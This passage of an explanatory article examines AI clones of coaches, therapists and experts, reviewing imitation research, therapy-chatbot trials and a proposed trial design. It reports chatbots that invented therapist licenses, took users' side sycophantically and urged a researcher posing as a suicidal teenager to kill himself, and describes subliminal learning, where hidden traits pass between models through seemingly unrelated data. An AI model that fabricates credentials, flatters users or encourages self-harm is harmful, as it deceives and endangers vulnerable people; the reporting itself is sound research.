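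A supervisor's narrow experience can also cancel the gain. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak supervisor may rely partly on the background. In the paper's analysis, if the student's photographs include the same share of unusual backgrounds as the supervisor's did, the student always does better than the supervisor, given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not improve however many labels it gets, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. The same problem may arise when a coach has worked almost entirely with chief executives and the coach's clone advises new managers.

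### Predicting a writer and writing like one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so training a model to imitate people can make it more capable than they are. Suppose a mathematician multiplies two large prime numbers, then writes down the product followed by the two primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor it, and factoring such a number can be beyond any known computer program. Similarly, a scientist can read a result off an instrument and report it, but a model predicting the report has to anticipate the result.

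Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who also worked on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model that predicts people well enough has to capture something about the thoughts and circumstances behind their words. He suggested that one could then ask the model what a person of great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might be able to extrapolate from real people.

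The reply is that a good imitator also reproduces its subject's limits. Predicting the next word has the same objective as behavioral cloning, so if a coach gives bad advice on a problem, training penalizes a model that assigns a high probability to good advice. The model uses its extra ability to predict the mistake. For example, to predict that a particular pupil will forget to carry the one, a model must be able to do the sum and identify the step she skips, but it still outputs her wrong answer.

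Earlier theoretical work described a "human simulator" problem, in which a model that learns from human supervision outputs what a person would say instead of its own best prediction. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make this problem look easier to avoid than it is. Their student models had little practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models, whereas future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people behave. A persona clone is closer to that future case, because its base model was trained on human writing and it is instructed to imitate one person.

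Both arguments can be right, because Yudkowsky's argument is about what a model must be able to work out, while the reply is about what it will then write. Sutskever's proposal avoids this objection by asking the model for an imagined, better person instead of a real one. A builder can similarly ask for the best possible advice in Goldsmith's manner, instead of the advice Goldsmith would give. The content is then left to the base model, and only the voice is taken from Goldsmith. If the advice is better than Goldsmith's, the clone has exceeded him, but not because of anything it copied from him.

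### What a persona does to accuracy

Giving a model an expert's title does not seem to supply this better content. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested 162 roles, many of them occupations, on 2,410 factual questions with four families of language models. Overall, the models were no more accurate with a role than without one.

However, the wrong role can make a model perform worse. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues reported in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) that models answered questions better when posing as experts in the relevant subject than as experts in another. When models played children of different ages in a game of choices, the way they explored their options resembled children's development. Both papers used models that are now well out of date, and the roles were types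 of people, whereas a persona clone has to imitate one particular person.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised with newer models) compared AI clones of 1,052 American adults with the people they copied. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for money and repeated the tests two weeks later. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 various combinations of this material and had it predict answers they had withheld. The table shows how often its predictions matched the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

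| Basis of the answer | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Clone given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Clone given the interview | 69.4% |
| Clone given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A clone given only demographic facts, such as age and race, did little better than choosing the most common answer. In a subset of 200 participants, its answers matched those of a model given no information about the person 75 percent of the time, and matched the person's own answers only 61 percent of the time. When the clone was given the interview and survey answers, it matched that model 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent. A clone built from a thin description thus mostly gives the base model's default answers, and the person's own material gradually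 replaces them.

Even a long interview left much for the base model to fill in. The interview contained the answers to about one in ten questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, if a participant mentions being a student but doesn't say whether she has a supervisor at work, a model can use general knowledge to infer that she probably doesn't. Removing 80 percent of the transcript lowered the clone's accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

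The clones were much less faithful in the five games. In one, the dictator game, a player divides money with someone who has no say. In economists' standard model, a self-interested player keeps everything, but many people share. The clones made choices closer to the money-maximizing ones than the participants did, and the interviews and surveys did not reduce this tendency. No version of the prompted clone predicted people's choices better than the average choice did.

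This is the closest Park and colleagues come to asking a model to play someone less calculating than itself, and the base model's tendencies still affect the clone's choices. A clone that keeps more of the money may earn more than its source, but it is a worse copy. It is also not a better player by every standard, since the participants may have wanted to share. When the researchers instead trained a different model on other participants' answers, it gave too much.

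### A philosopher and his double

The 2023 study *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* also compared a clone with its source, this time an expert. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his writing on consciousness. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, then showed readers Dennett's answer to each question alongside four from the model.

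Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 percent, and the researchers had expected 80. On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's.

The results on those two questions do not show that the model was a better philosopher than Dennett. The experts were asked to identify Dennett's answer, so they could pick one of the model's because it sounded more like him than his own did. The model also had four chances on each question, while Dennett had one. Some of the model's answers misstated his views, and a reader who trusted the resemblance might not notice.

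### Readers who preferred the imitation

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested quality, among other things, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They had language models and human writers produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The human writers came from leading American master's programs in creative writing and received 20 excerpts from the author they were imitating, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

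At first, three models worked from the same instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, each on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into short excerpts and trained each copy to produce an excerpt when given a description of its content. The training data excluded the passages that the humans and models would later imitate.

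The readers were 28 writers from the same programs, who never judged their own work, and 516 other people with college degrees. They saw a human passage and a model's passage without knowing which was which. The table shows the approximate share of comparisons in which readers chose the model, calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
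|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Other readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Here, fine-tuning on one author's books improved the base model. The prompted models wrote in a recognizable style, with many clichés, that trained readers disliked. Fine-tuning removed much of that style. A program for detecting AI writing flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. A base model trained on the writing of millions of people can thus give a persona bad habits as well as knowledge, and the person's own texts can correct those habits.

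The base model still supplied much of the skill. The fine-tuned models' success wasn't clearly related to how much the author had written, which suggests that even a small body of work was enough to redirect an ability the model already had. The instructions also helped, because each described the content of a passage the author had written, so the model didn't have to invent what happened.

The results for individual authors are less certain than the averages. Readers preferred the model's writing more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors, but each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage. Short passages also give little evidence of whether a model could sustain a novel.

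The models competed against other writers who were imitating the author, which is not how those writers would normally work. Readers saw the author's original passage as a reference when they compared style but not when they compared quality, and Chakrabarty and colleagues never asked them whether the model wrote better than the author.

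## What do coaching and therapy clones inherit from their source?

The builder of a persona clone usually works with whatever the expert has already written or recorded. This material contains the expert's mistakes as well as their expertise, and it leaves out much of what the expert does with a client. The base model also adds its own errors.

### What builders put into a clone

The American psychologist Martin Seligman helped found positive psychology, which studies well-being instead of mental illness. Politico's *A New Kind of AI Copy Can Fully Replicate Famous People* describes how his former student Yukun Zhao and a team in Beijing and Wuhan spent two months building a copy of him called Ask Martin, at first without his knowledge. They meant it for Chinese people with anxiety or depression, who have trouble finding a therapist. The team trained it on 15 of his books and, according to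 Seligman in Positive Leadership's *Paving the way to positivity (with Dr. Martin Seligman)*, also used his speeches. In that interview he called the bot a better therapist and coach than he is, but the only test he described there was sending one correspondent an answer copied from the bot, for which the correspondent thanked him.

*How Kareen Walsh Used AI to Build a Coaching App* (Kuta, 2025) describes how a business coach made an AI copy of herself. Walsh and a team of experts built the app, Hey Kareen, in about six months by combining two existing software platforms with her own material. Friends tested it by texting Walsh a question and then asking the app the same question. They told her the two answers were almost word for word the same. This is good evidence that the app copies her closely, but the test didn't check whether the answers were right.

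Coaches without a team can use Delphi, a company that turns a person's content and instructions into a chatbot with that person's voice. Newser's *AI Puts Tony Robbins at Your Beck and Call* reports that Delphi combines several language models with a system trained on years of books, talks and workshops. One customer, the dating coach Matthew Hussey, says his bot has handled more than a million conversations.

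The Straits Times reports that Jeremy Allaire's AI double at Circle began as a writing assistant he built with Claude, and that employees can now try out ideas on it before bringing them to him. Because Allaire included internal messages, the double has some record of how he runs the company in practice, which most commercial clones lack.

In China, the obstetrician Duan Tao has a clone on AQ, a health app from Ant Group. Malay Mail (2026) reports that he chose textbooks, clinical case studies and posts from his social media accounts for it. The South China Morning Post reports that Ant's doctor clones run on the company's own medical model and that each doctor's team trains the clone. An answer given under Duan's name may therefore reflect his own opinion, a textbook or Ant's model.

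### Old claims and missing subjects

A clone that answers from an archive can be only as good as the archive. AskTuring, which sells software that answers questions about documents, tells customers that when the software uses only their documents, its accuracy depends on how current and reliable those documents are.

Seligman, for example, has revised the theory in his 2011 book *Flourish*, which divided well-being into five parts with the initials PERMA: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. By 2023 he wanted the M to stand for "mattering", the difference a person makes to family, company or planet. He told Positive Leadership that people find questions about mattering easier to answer, and that managers can increase it but can do little about meaning. A clone trained on his books would probably still tell a manager to work on meaning. Adding the interview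 to the archive might not help much, because Seligman went back to "meaning" when he listed the five parts later in the same conversation. "Meaning" would also remain far more common in his record, and so the likelier answer. Nobody seems to have checked what Ask Martin says about it.

This will get worse for clones that stay in use after their source's career ends. Walsh hopes hers will keep working long after she loses interest in coaching, and Seligman told Politico he was enchanted that his work could be useful after his death.

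His revision is a refinement, so a manager who follows the old version will suffer little harm. Plainly false claims are a bigger worry. Gizmodo, writing about clones of self-help authors, calls the self-help industry "undoubtedly filled with bunk research and bad advice". It is fairly safe to infer that a clone of such an author passes on the bad advice, because clones of chess players reproduce even their players' blunders.

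The archive may also contain nothing on the user's question. Lenny Rachitsky writes and podcasts about product management, and his Delphi clone, Lennybot, has about 100 conversations a day. In an article in The Straits Times, the journalist Sarah Kessler describes asking it for help with an imaginary peanut brittle company. When she said that her customers were children, it replied that she was really selling to their parents. The advice is sensible, but a user can't tell whether it came from Rachitsky's thinking about products or from the base model's general knowledge of marketing.

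Builders can decide what happens when the expert's documents don't cover a question. Humata's *Chat Settings*, a guide to another program that answers from documents, describes one mode that refuses to answer if the documents don't contain the information, one that may add outside information, and one that uses the documents only loosely. Delphi lets its customers block whole subjects. A bot that refuses inherits the gaps in the expert's material, which is frustrating but honest. If the bot answers anyway, the search program may retrieve the closest passages in the archive even when none is very relevant, and the bot may then present advice about software as advice about candy.

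### Advice for a different kind of client

Experts learn what works from their own clients, but a clone often serves different people. The executive coach Alisa Cohn, who has worked with Google, Microsoft and Pfizer, now points prospective clients who can't afford her fee to her AI double, according to The Straits Times. The gap between the two groups is even wider for the spiritual teacher David Ghiyam, who charges $15,000 an hour for private coaching and offers his clone for as little as $1 a month, Gizmodo reports.

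These prices show that the clients differ. It is plausible that this difference leads to bad advice, but that is an inference. Walsh mostly coaches entrepreneurs, who have already chosen to take risks. Encouragement to act boldly may suit someone with savings and a working business but be poor advice for an employee with a mortgage who asks the app whether to resign. Walsh would probably ask about the mortgage, but her articles may never mention that risk because her usual readers don't need the warning.

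Duan practices at a hospital in Shanghai. *The ethics of Ant Afu* (Miranda Qianyu Wang, 2026) cites a report that roughly 55 percent of the app's users live in lower-tier cities, where medical care is scarcer. That figure covers the whole app, so the proportion among Duan's own users may differ. "Come in for a scan if the pain returns" is safe advice for a patient ten minutes from a hospital, but it may be less safe for one who lives far away. In the earlier example of cows and camels, a student model gained less from its supervisor when the two had seen different mixtures of cases, which suggests why a difference between Duan's patients and the clone's users matters.

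### What experts publish and what they do

Coaches spend much of their time finding out which advice applies to each client, whereas a book gives every reader the same advice. Seligman told Positive Leadership that he spends the first month with a client trying to learn their life story and the second planning treatment. Walsh gets to know most of her clients in two-day sessions. Gizmodo describes advice tailored to the individual as Hussey's selling point as a coach.

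Seligman teaches people to respond to good news by asking about it in detail, so that the other person relives the moment. When his wife won a photography prize, he asked whether it was for her picture of a swan at Blenheim. By his account, the first step was to show her that he knew what she was talking about. Ask Martin can explain the technique and ask a user for details, but it lacks the personal knowledge that let Seligman mention the swan.

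No study appears to have compared what a coach publishes with what the same coach does in sessions, so the size of this gap is unknown. It may be possible to narrow the gap. Seligman and his colleagues gave ChatGPT 50 random thoughts from each of 26 people, along with facts such as age and education, and had it write each person's life story. All but one said the story was totally or mostly accurate. That is encouraging, although people tend to accept vague descriptions of their personality that would fit almost anyone.

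### Errors that the technology adds

Some of a clone's errors don't come from its source. A simple way to identify them is to ask the expert the same question. If the expert gives the same wrong answer, the clone inherited the error, but the technology probably added it if the expert rejects the clone's answer.

Language models sometimes invent facts. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* found that therapist characters made by Instagram users made up license numbers, practices and education when pressed. Those characters did not copy real people, but when a clone invents something, it also misrepresents a real person, as the model of Daniel Dennett did when it misstated his views. Duan himself warns that AI can hallucinate and wants people to make the final decision.

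Chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is using them. Stanford research reported in Columbia Magazine suggests that talking over personal matters with a chatbot can make people less empathetic, because it consistently takes their side in conflicts with friends and colleagues. An article from Northeastern University criticizes a clone of the spiritual author Deepak Chopra for the same tendency, and says that real teachers are meant to make people uncomfortable. Lennybot's answer about the peanut brittle shows that a clone can contradict its user, at least when little is at stake. But a coach valued for saying what nobody else will has the most to lose from an agreeable copy.

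A chatbot that agrees with a user in crisis is dangerous. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a psychiatrist who posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy to test ten popular chatbots, several of which urged him to kill himself. The article warns that chatbots may miss even obvious cues of suicide risk. Delphi's bots refer users who ask about self-harm to a hotline, which works only if the system recognizes that the question is about self-harm.

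Those cues were in the users' words, but a clone that receives only text also misses a client's face, posture and long silences. No one has measured how much harm this does either. Users of a realistic clone may not notice the loss. Miranda Qianyu Wang notes that patients on Afu see the doctor's photograph and can make simulated phone calls to an imitation of the doctor's voice, which creates the illusion of a consultation. They may assume the doctor would notice if something sounded wrong.

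### Traits that pass between models

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can inherit another's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the remaining numbers, after which the student also favored owls.

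The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Blank and colleagues explain that the teacher's instruction works much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity at every step. The vector makes the teacher favor owls and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same internal structure can best reproduce the teacher's output by learning a similar vector, so it comes to favor owls too. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

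The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about favorite animals before training, and in up to 50.4 percent after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The figure fell to 12.9 percent when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on.

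Later studies differ on what transfer requires. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer even between models that did not share starting weights, training text, size or architecture, and without the small add-on. But transfer between model families seems to be much weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

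A human coach doesn't share a base model with the clone, so there is no known way for a model trained on the coach's shopping lists to pick up the coach's beliefs about grief, except through ordinary clues in the wording. Subliminal learning is therefore mainly a risk when one model is copied from another, though this is an inference from the mechanism, since none of these experiments used a human teacher.

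It could still affect a persona clone if its builder uses another model to write some of the training material. Goldsmith did something like this when he asked other chatbots how he would reply and kept the parts he liked. He could judge whether an answer sounded like him, but he could not have detected a trait hidden in the choice of words by reading it. If the chatbot and the clone came from different model families, as Claude and GPT-3.5 do, few such traits would probably have transferred. The risk is greater when a builder trains each new version of a clone on the previous version's answers.

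### One wrong rule and 20,000 clients

Suppose a coach believes in a rule that is wrong for one client in ten. With 20 new clients a week, the coach misadvises two of them. A clone that applies the same rule to 20,000 people a week misadvises 2,000. Over 30 years of 50 working weeks, the coach would misadvise 3,000 people, a number the clone reaches in a week and a half. The coach may also occasionally forget the rule, or drop it when a client looks doubtful, while a clone sampled at a low temperature applies it every time.

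The clone's numbers are plausible. Duan's avatar completed 160,000 consultations in about half a year, or roughly 6,000 a week, according to Yicai Global's *Ant Afu Has Become China's Top AI Health Management App* (Malay Mail gives the figure as patients, not consultations). An Ant vice president told FutureCIO (2026) that the company's goal includes "enabling every leading doctor's expertise and experience to reach many more patients".

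A clone also spreads its source's good advice. In the example, 18,000 people a week get advice that is right for them, and many might otherwise have had none. Duan told Yicai Global that about 70 percent of patients' questions are basic and often repetitive. An experienced obstetrician probably worked out good answers to those long ago.

A fairer comparison is with 1,000 human coaches who see 20 clients each. Suppose each coach has an independent 10 percent chance of believing the wrong rule. About 100 coaches will believe it and misadvise about a tenth of their clients. That is about 200 of the 20,000 clients overall, and usually between 150 and 250. If one clone serves all 20,000 clients and its source had the same 10 percent chance of believing the rule, the average is also 200. But there is a 90 percent chance that nobody is misadvised and a 10 percent chance that 2,000 people are. Copying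 one expert here leaves the expected number of errors the same but makes them happen together, and a client who asks the clone for a second opinion will get the same advice.

### Can a builder correct the error once?

Defenders of clones can reply that an error is easier to fix in one system than in 100 coaches. Someone would have to persuade each coach separately, and some would refuse, while a doctor's team at Ant has only one clone to correct.

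A clone can also make errors easier to discover. Suppose advice based on the wrong rule raises the share of clients who have a bad result from 10 to 15 percent. An investigator would need to give the advice to about 690 clients and withhold it from another 690 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A coach with 20 clients a week would need well over a year to see that many people. The clone would see them in half a day, though their results would take longer to come in.

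This advantage exists only if someone records how clients fare, and builders generally record conversations instead. Elite Content Marketer, a guide to online tools, suggests that Delphi's customers can use their audience's questions to find gaps in their content. Customers can find missing subjects this way, but not wrong answers that satisfied the person who asked.

The expert can check the clone's answers for fabrications and misquotations, but would miss errors they share with the clone, such as the excessive confidence in the earlier example. Finding those errors takes a different judge or a record of outcomes. Ruby Wang (2026) reports in *When the Algorithm Starts Seeing the Patient First* that Chinese doctor avatars can pass complex cases to a human for review, but an inherited error may turn up in a simple case that nobody passes on. Zhang Wenhong, a leading Chinese specialist in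 infectious diseases, warns in Malay Mail that if doctors come to rely on AI without systematic training, they will lose the ability to judge whether it is right.

A clone may even shield its source from correction. An employee who might once have argued with Allaire in person may instead try an objection on his clone, drop it if the reply is negative, and never raise it with him. Nobody has reported this at Circle, but it is a natural risk of letting people rehearse with a copy of their boss.

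How hard it is to correct a false claim depends on how the builder made the clone. If the clone retrieves the claim from a stored passage, deleting or replacing that passage may be enough. If the builder fine-tuned the model on the passage, the correction requires more training. For a famous author, the base model may already have learned the claim from the published books.

The person a clone is named after may not be able to order its repair. Zhao's team controls Ask Martin, and according to Politico, it isn't clear that Seligman could have blocked it if he had wanted to. Even a prompt repair doesn't help people who have already acted on the advice, unless the builder kept a record of who they were and tells them.

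## Has a coaching or therapy clone been shown to outdo its source?

No published study seems to have randomly assigned clients to an expert or that expert's clone and compared the clients' outcomes. Goldsmith and Seligman have both praised their bots above themselves, but neither has reported results for clients. The closest evidence comes from trials of bots not modeled on a particular person and from one experiment with bots modeled on the client.

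### Therapy bots built by teams

The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began building Therabot at Dartmouth College in 2019. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports that it was the first mental health chatbot built on generative AI to produce clinical results in a published trial. The trial included roughly 200 people who had conditions such as depression and anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. Half used the bot and the rest went on a waiting list. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, an article by a company in the field, reports that symptoms fell over eight weeks by about 51 percent for depression, 31 percent for anxiety and 19 percent for eating concerns. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without the bot.

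MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) reported that trained bots can be as effective as human clinicians, or more so. The Therabot trial can't show that, because it had no group treated by human therapists. Jacobson himself claims, in The Public's Radio's *The artificial intelligence therapist can see you now*, that the effects resemble those in the best trials of psychotherapy. But those trials treated different patients, and some may have used a tougher comparison than a waiting list. Therabot also had help from staff, who stepped in 15 times over suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct the bot.

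Another bot, Kai, did better than human therapists on some measures. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point scale, anxiety fell 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy. That is about 0.45 standard deviations, based on the spread of scores in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to analyze the same trial. However, anxiety also fell 2.15 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, so group therapy apparently did no more for anxiety than waiting did, which makes it a weak comparison. On depression, ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* describes Kai and group therapy as similar. According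 to a news release on EurekAlert!, Kai also had a human support team on call day and night.

The results of a smaller trial in China leaned toward human counselors instead. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026) assigned 90 anxious young adults to a chatbot, to student counselors who typed their replies, or to no treatment. Anxiety fell 1.94 points with the chatbot and 3.57 with the students over four weeks, but neither group was significantly less anxious than the untreated one at the end. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and the counselors were undergraduates with three months of training, so the trial is weak evidence of what a current model or a leading therapist could do.

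None of these trials shows what special instructions add to a general model. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It compared ChatMind, a bot instructed to practice a short, goal-oriented kind of therapy, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment. After three weeks, compared with no treatment, depression had fallen 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind and 0.44 more with ChatGPT, a gap of only 0.03 between the bots. But the two bot groups had only 44 and 60 people, so the trial could easily have missed a true gap of 0.3. ChatMind copies a method rather than a person, but a persona clone also needs to be compared with a general model.

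### A coach behind an avatar

In Barger's coaching trial, *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, the "AI" coach was actually a human. Each of 52 graduate students had a single one-hour video session. Half saw their coach normally, while the other half saw a cartoon-like avatar with a slightly robotic voice and believed they were talking to an AI. The same five professional coaches ran both kinds of session, and software kept them from noticing which kind they were in, with a few exceptions.

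Afterward, the students rated the working alliance, meaning how well client and coach agree on goals and methods and how strong their bond is. The average was 74.5 out of 84 with a visible coach and 72.7 with the avatar, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations that could easily be chance. The trial was too small to rule out anything from a small advantage for the avatar to a large disadvantage.

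Barger's avatar gave the coach's own replies, so the trial tests whether clients accept coaching from something they take for a machine. They mostly did, but the trial can't measure how well any software coaches. The Chinese trial instead varied the therapist and kept clients' beliefs the same, by telling both treated groups that their therapist was an AI. Neither trial compared a human with a clone of that human.

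### Ratings of skill

Other studies have experts judge what a bot writes. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes one by Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues, in which 65 students with mild to moderate distress each had a 30-minute session of cognitive behavioral therapy with a chatbot. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on a standard 66-point scale of therapist competence. The bot averaged 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies, and reached the usual pass mark of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. It was better at showing warmth and worse at fitting its techniques to the individual student.

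That comparison is indirect because the human therapists had different clients and raters. Herbener also points out that visible skill is not the same as clinical effectiveness.

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI models with licensed therapists. The researchers work on Limbic, a commercial therapy bot that adds a layer of clinical reasoning to a general model. In their experiment, 227 people had a live session with a plain model, the same model plus the layer, or a licensed therapist. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the model with the layer above both the plain model and the therapists. The participants rated it about the same as the therapists.

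Limbic also reports that 52 percent of the heaviest users of the app's clinical layer recovered, compared with 33 percent of lighter users. Users were not randomly assigned to heavy or light use, and people who are already getting better may be more willing to work through structured sessions.

Expert ratings don't all favor AI. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025) reports that 75 professionals and trainees preferred a human therapist's transcript to one from ChatGPT, but they read only one transcript from each.

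In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues gave 17 therapists and several chatbots the same scripted messages from two fictional clients. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. The therapists criticized the bots for advising too much and asking too little. They may well be right, but the script stayed the same whatever the reply, so the study could not show which approach helps. It also treated therapists' practice as the standard, which would count against a bot that had found a better approach.

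### Engagement, liking and resemblance

*Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot cloned from its user is more engaging than a generic counselor bot. The 180 participants talked with the generic bot, a bot that copied their own writing style, or one that also copied how they would support a friend. Both self-clones produced more emotional and cognitive engagement, including interest and a sense that the approach suited the participant's goals. The experiment did not measure whether symptoms improved, and Shirvani and colleagues note that engagement doesn't guarantee better outcomes.

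In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, 39 percent of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62 percent of the ChatGPT group, yet the two groups improved about equally. Heavy use can even be a bad sign, because a client may write every night when she is getting lonelier and stop once she has solved her problem.

How much clients like a coach or therapist is a better clue, because those who report a strong alliance tend to do better. But improving may be what makes clients think well of the bot. Barger also cites research suggesting that alliance scores partly reflect a client's general ability to form satisfying relationships. In another study she describes, users of the chatbot Wysa formed no working alliance with it, but most still reached their goal of becoming more resilient.

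Builders of clones care most about how closely a clone resembles the expert, but this measure is the least suited to showing that the clone is better. A clone can outdo its source only by acting differently, so a test like the one Kareen Walsh's friends ran, which compared the app's answers with her own, would count every such improvement as an error. Faithful copying can also do harm. Mental health professionals interviewed for *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) worried that a self-clone might reinforce its user's negative beliefs about themselves.

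### A trial that would answer the question

Researchers could randomly assign one expert's prospective clients to the expert, the clone, or the clone's base model. The base model would have the same general instructions about coaching and safety as the clone, but none of the expert's writings, recordings or manner. Comparing the clone with the expert would show whether it exceeds its source, and comparing it with the base model would show whether the expert's material contributed to that result.

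The expert should work as usual, even if that means meeting clients face to face, because typing into a chat window would handicap someone who relies on facial expressions. The two bots should look alike and have the same name. Otherwise, clients might try harder with a bot named after a famous coach than with an anonymous one, which would make the clone seem more effective than it is.

The researchers also need an outcome measure that neither the expert nor the client's fondness for the bot can easily influence. For an executive coach, colleagues who don't know which coaching a manager received could rate the manager's behavior before the trial and six months later. For a therapist, a clinician who doesn't know which group each client is in could interview them. The analysis should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even those who quit, because leaving them out would make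 a treatment look better than it is if the people it fails tend to quit.

The number of clients needed depends on *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. With *n* clients in each group, chance alone makes the measured difference vary by about √(2/*n*). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference at the usual level of significance, that difference must be about 2.8 times as large as this chance variation:

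*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 16/*d*².

Detecting a difference as large as the one between Kai and group therapy would take only about 80 clients per group. But a clone and its source give much the same advice, so the difference between them is likely to be smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 400 clients per group, or 1,200 across three groups. Detecting 0.1 takes 1,600 per group, or 4,800 in all. Given the spread of scores among the Israeli students, 0.2 standard deviations is about one point on the 21-point anxiety scale, and 0.1 is about half a point.

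Dropouts raise the number of clients each group needs. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, 64 percent of the students completed the follow-up three months later. At that rate, each group would have to start with about 620 clients to finish with 400. Adjusting for clients' starting scores lowers the number needed. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.6, the adjustment reduces the 400 to about 256.

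The expert's capacity limits the size of a trial, because the bots can take any number of clients. A coach who sees 20 people at a time for ten weeks each gets through about 100 a year. Seeing 400 would take four years and seeing 1,600 would take sixteen, by which time the base model in the trial would be obsolete. Giving the clone more clients than the expert helps a little, since a trial with 250 clients for the expert and 1,000 for the clone is as sensitive as one with 400 each. But the expert must still see at least 200 clients for the trial to detect a difference of 0.2, however many the clone takes.

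A more practical trial would use 20 experts, each with a clone and 20 clients. Together they would see 400 people in ten weeks. The trial would need somewhat more clients if some clones did much better than others. It would show whether clones exceed their sources on average, but not whether Goldsmith's clone exceeds Goldsmith.

### What the results would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
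| Clone beats both the expert and the plain model | The clone exceeds its source, and the persona contributes to its success |
| Clone and plain model do equally well, and both beat the expert | The clone exceeds its source, but the base model is responsible |
| Plain model beats the clone, and the clone beats the expert | The clone exceeds its source despite the persona, which makes the model worse |
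| Expert beats the clone, and the clone beats the plain model | The clone keeps some of the expert's skill and may suit people who can't see the expert |
| Expert beats both bots, which do equally well | The clone has gained nothing from the expert that helps clients |
| All three do equally well | All of them may work, or none of them |

A study can show only that two groups did approximately equally well. With 400 clients in each group, a measured difference of zero would be consistent with a true difference of up to about 0.14 standard deviations in either direction.

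A waiting-list control group would resolve the ambiguity in the last row, as it did for group therapy in the Kai trial. Without one, a clone could appear perfect even if the expert's coaching has no effect.

If clients could use the clone at any hour, they might improve more than the coach's clients because they had more coaching rather than better coaching. Giving every client the same number of sessions would separate the two explanations. If the clone beat the plain model, the reason might only be that a general model advises better when it has a good coaching book. To find out whether it matters whose book it is, the researchers would have to give another group of clients a clone of a different coach.
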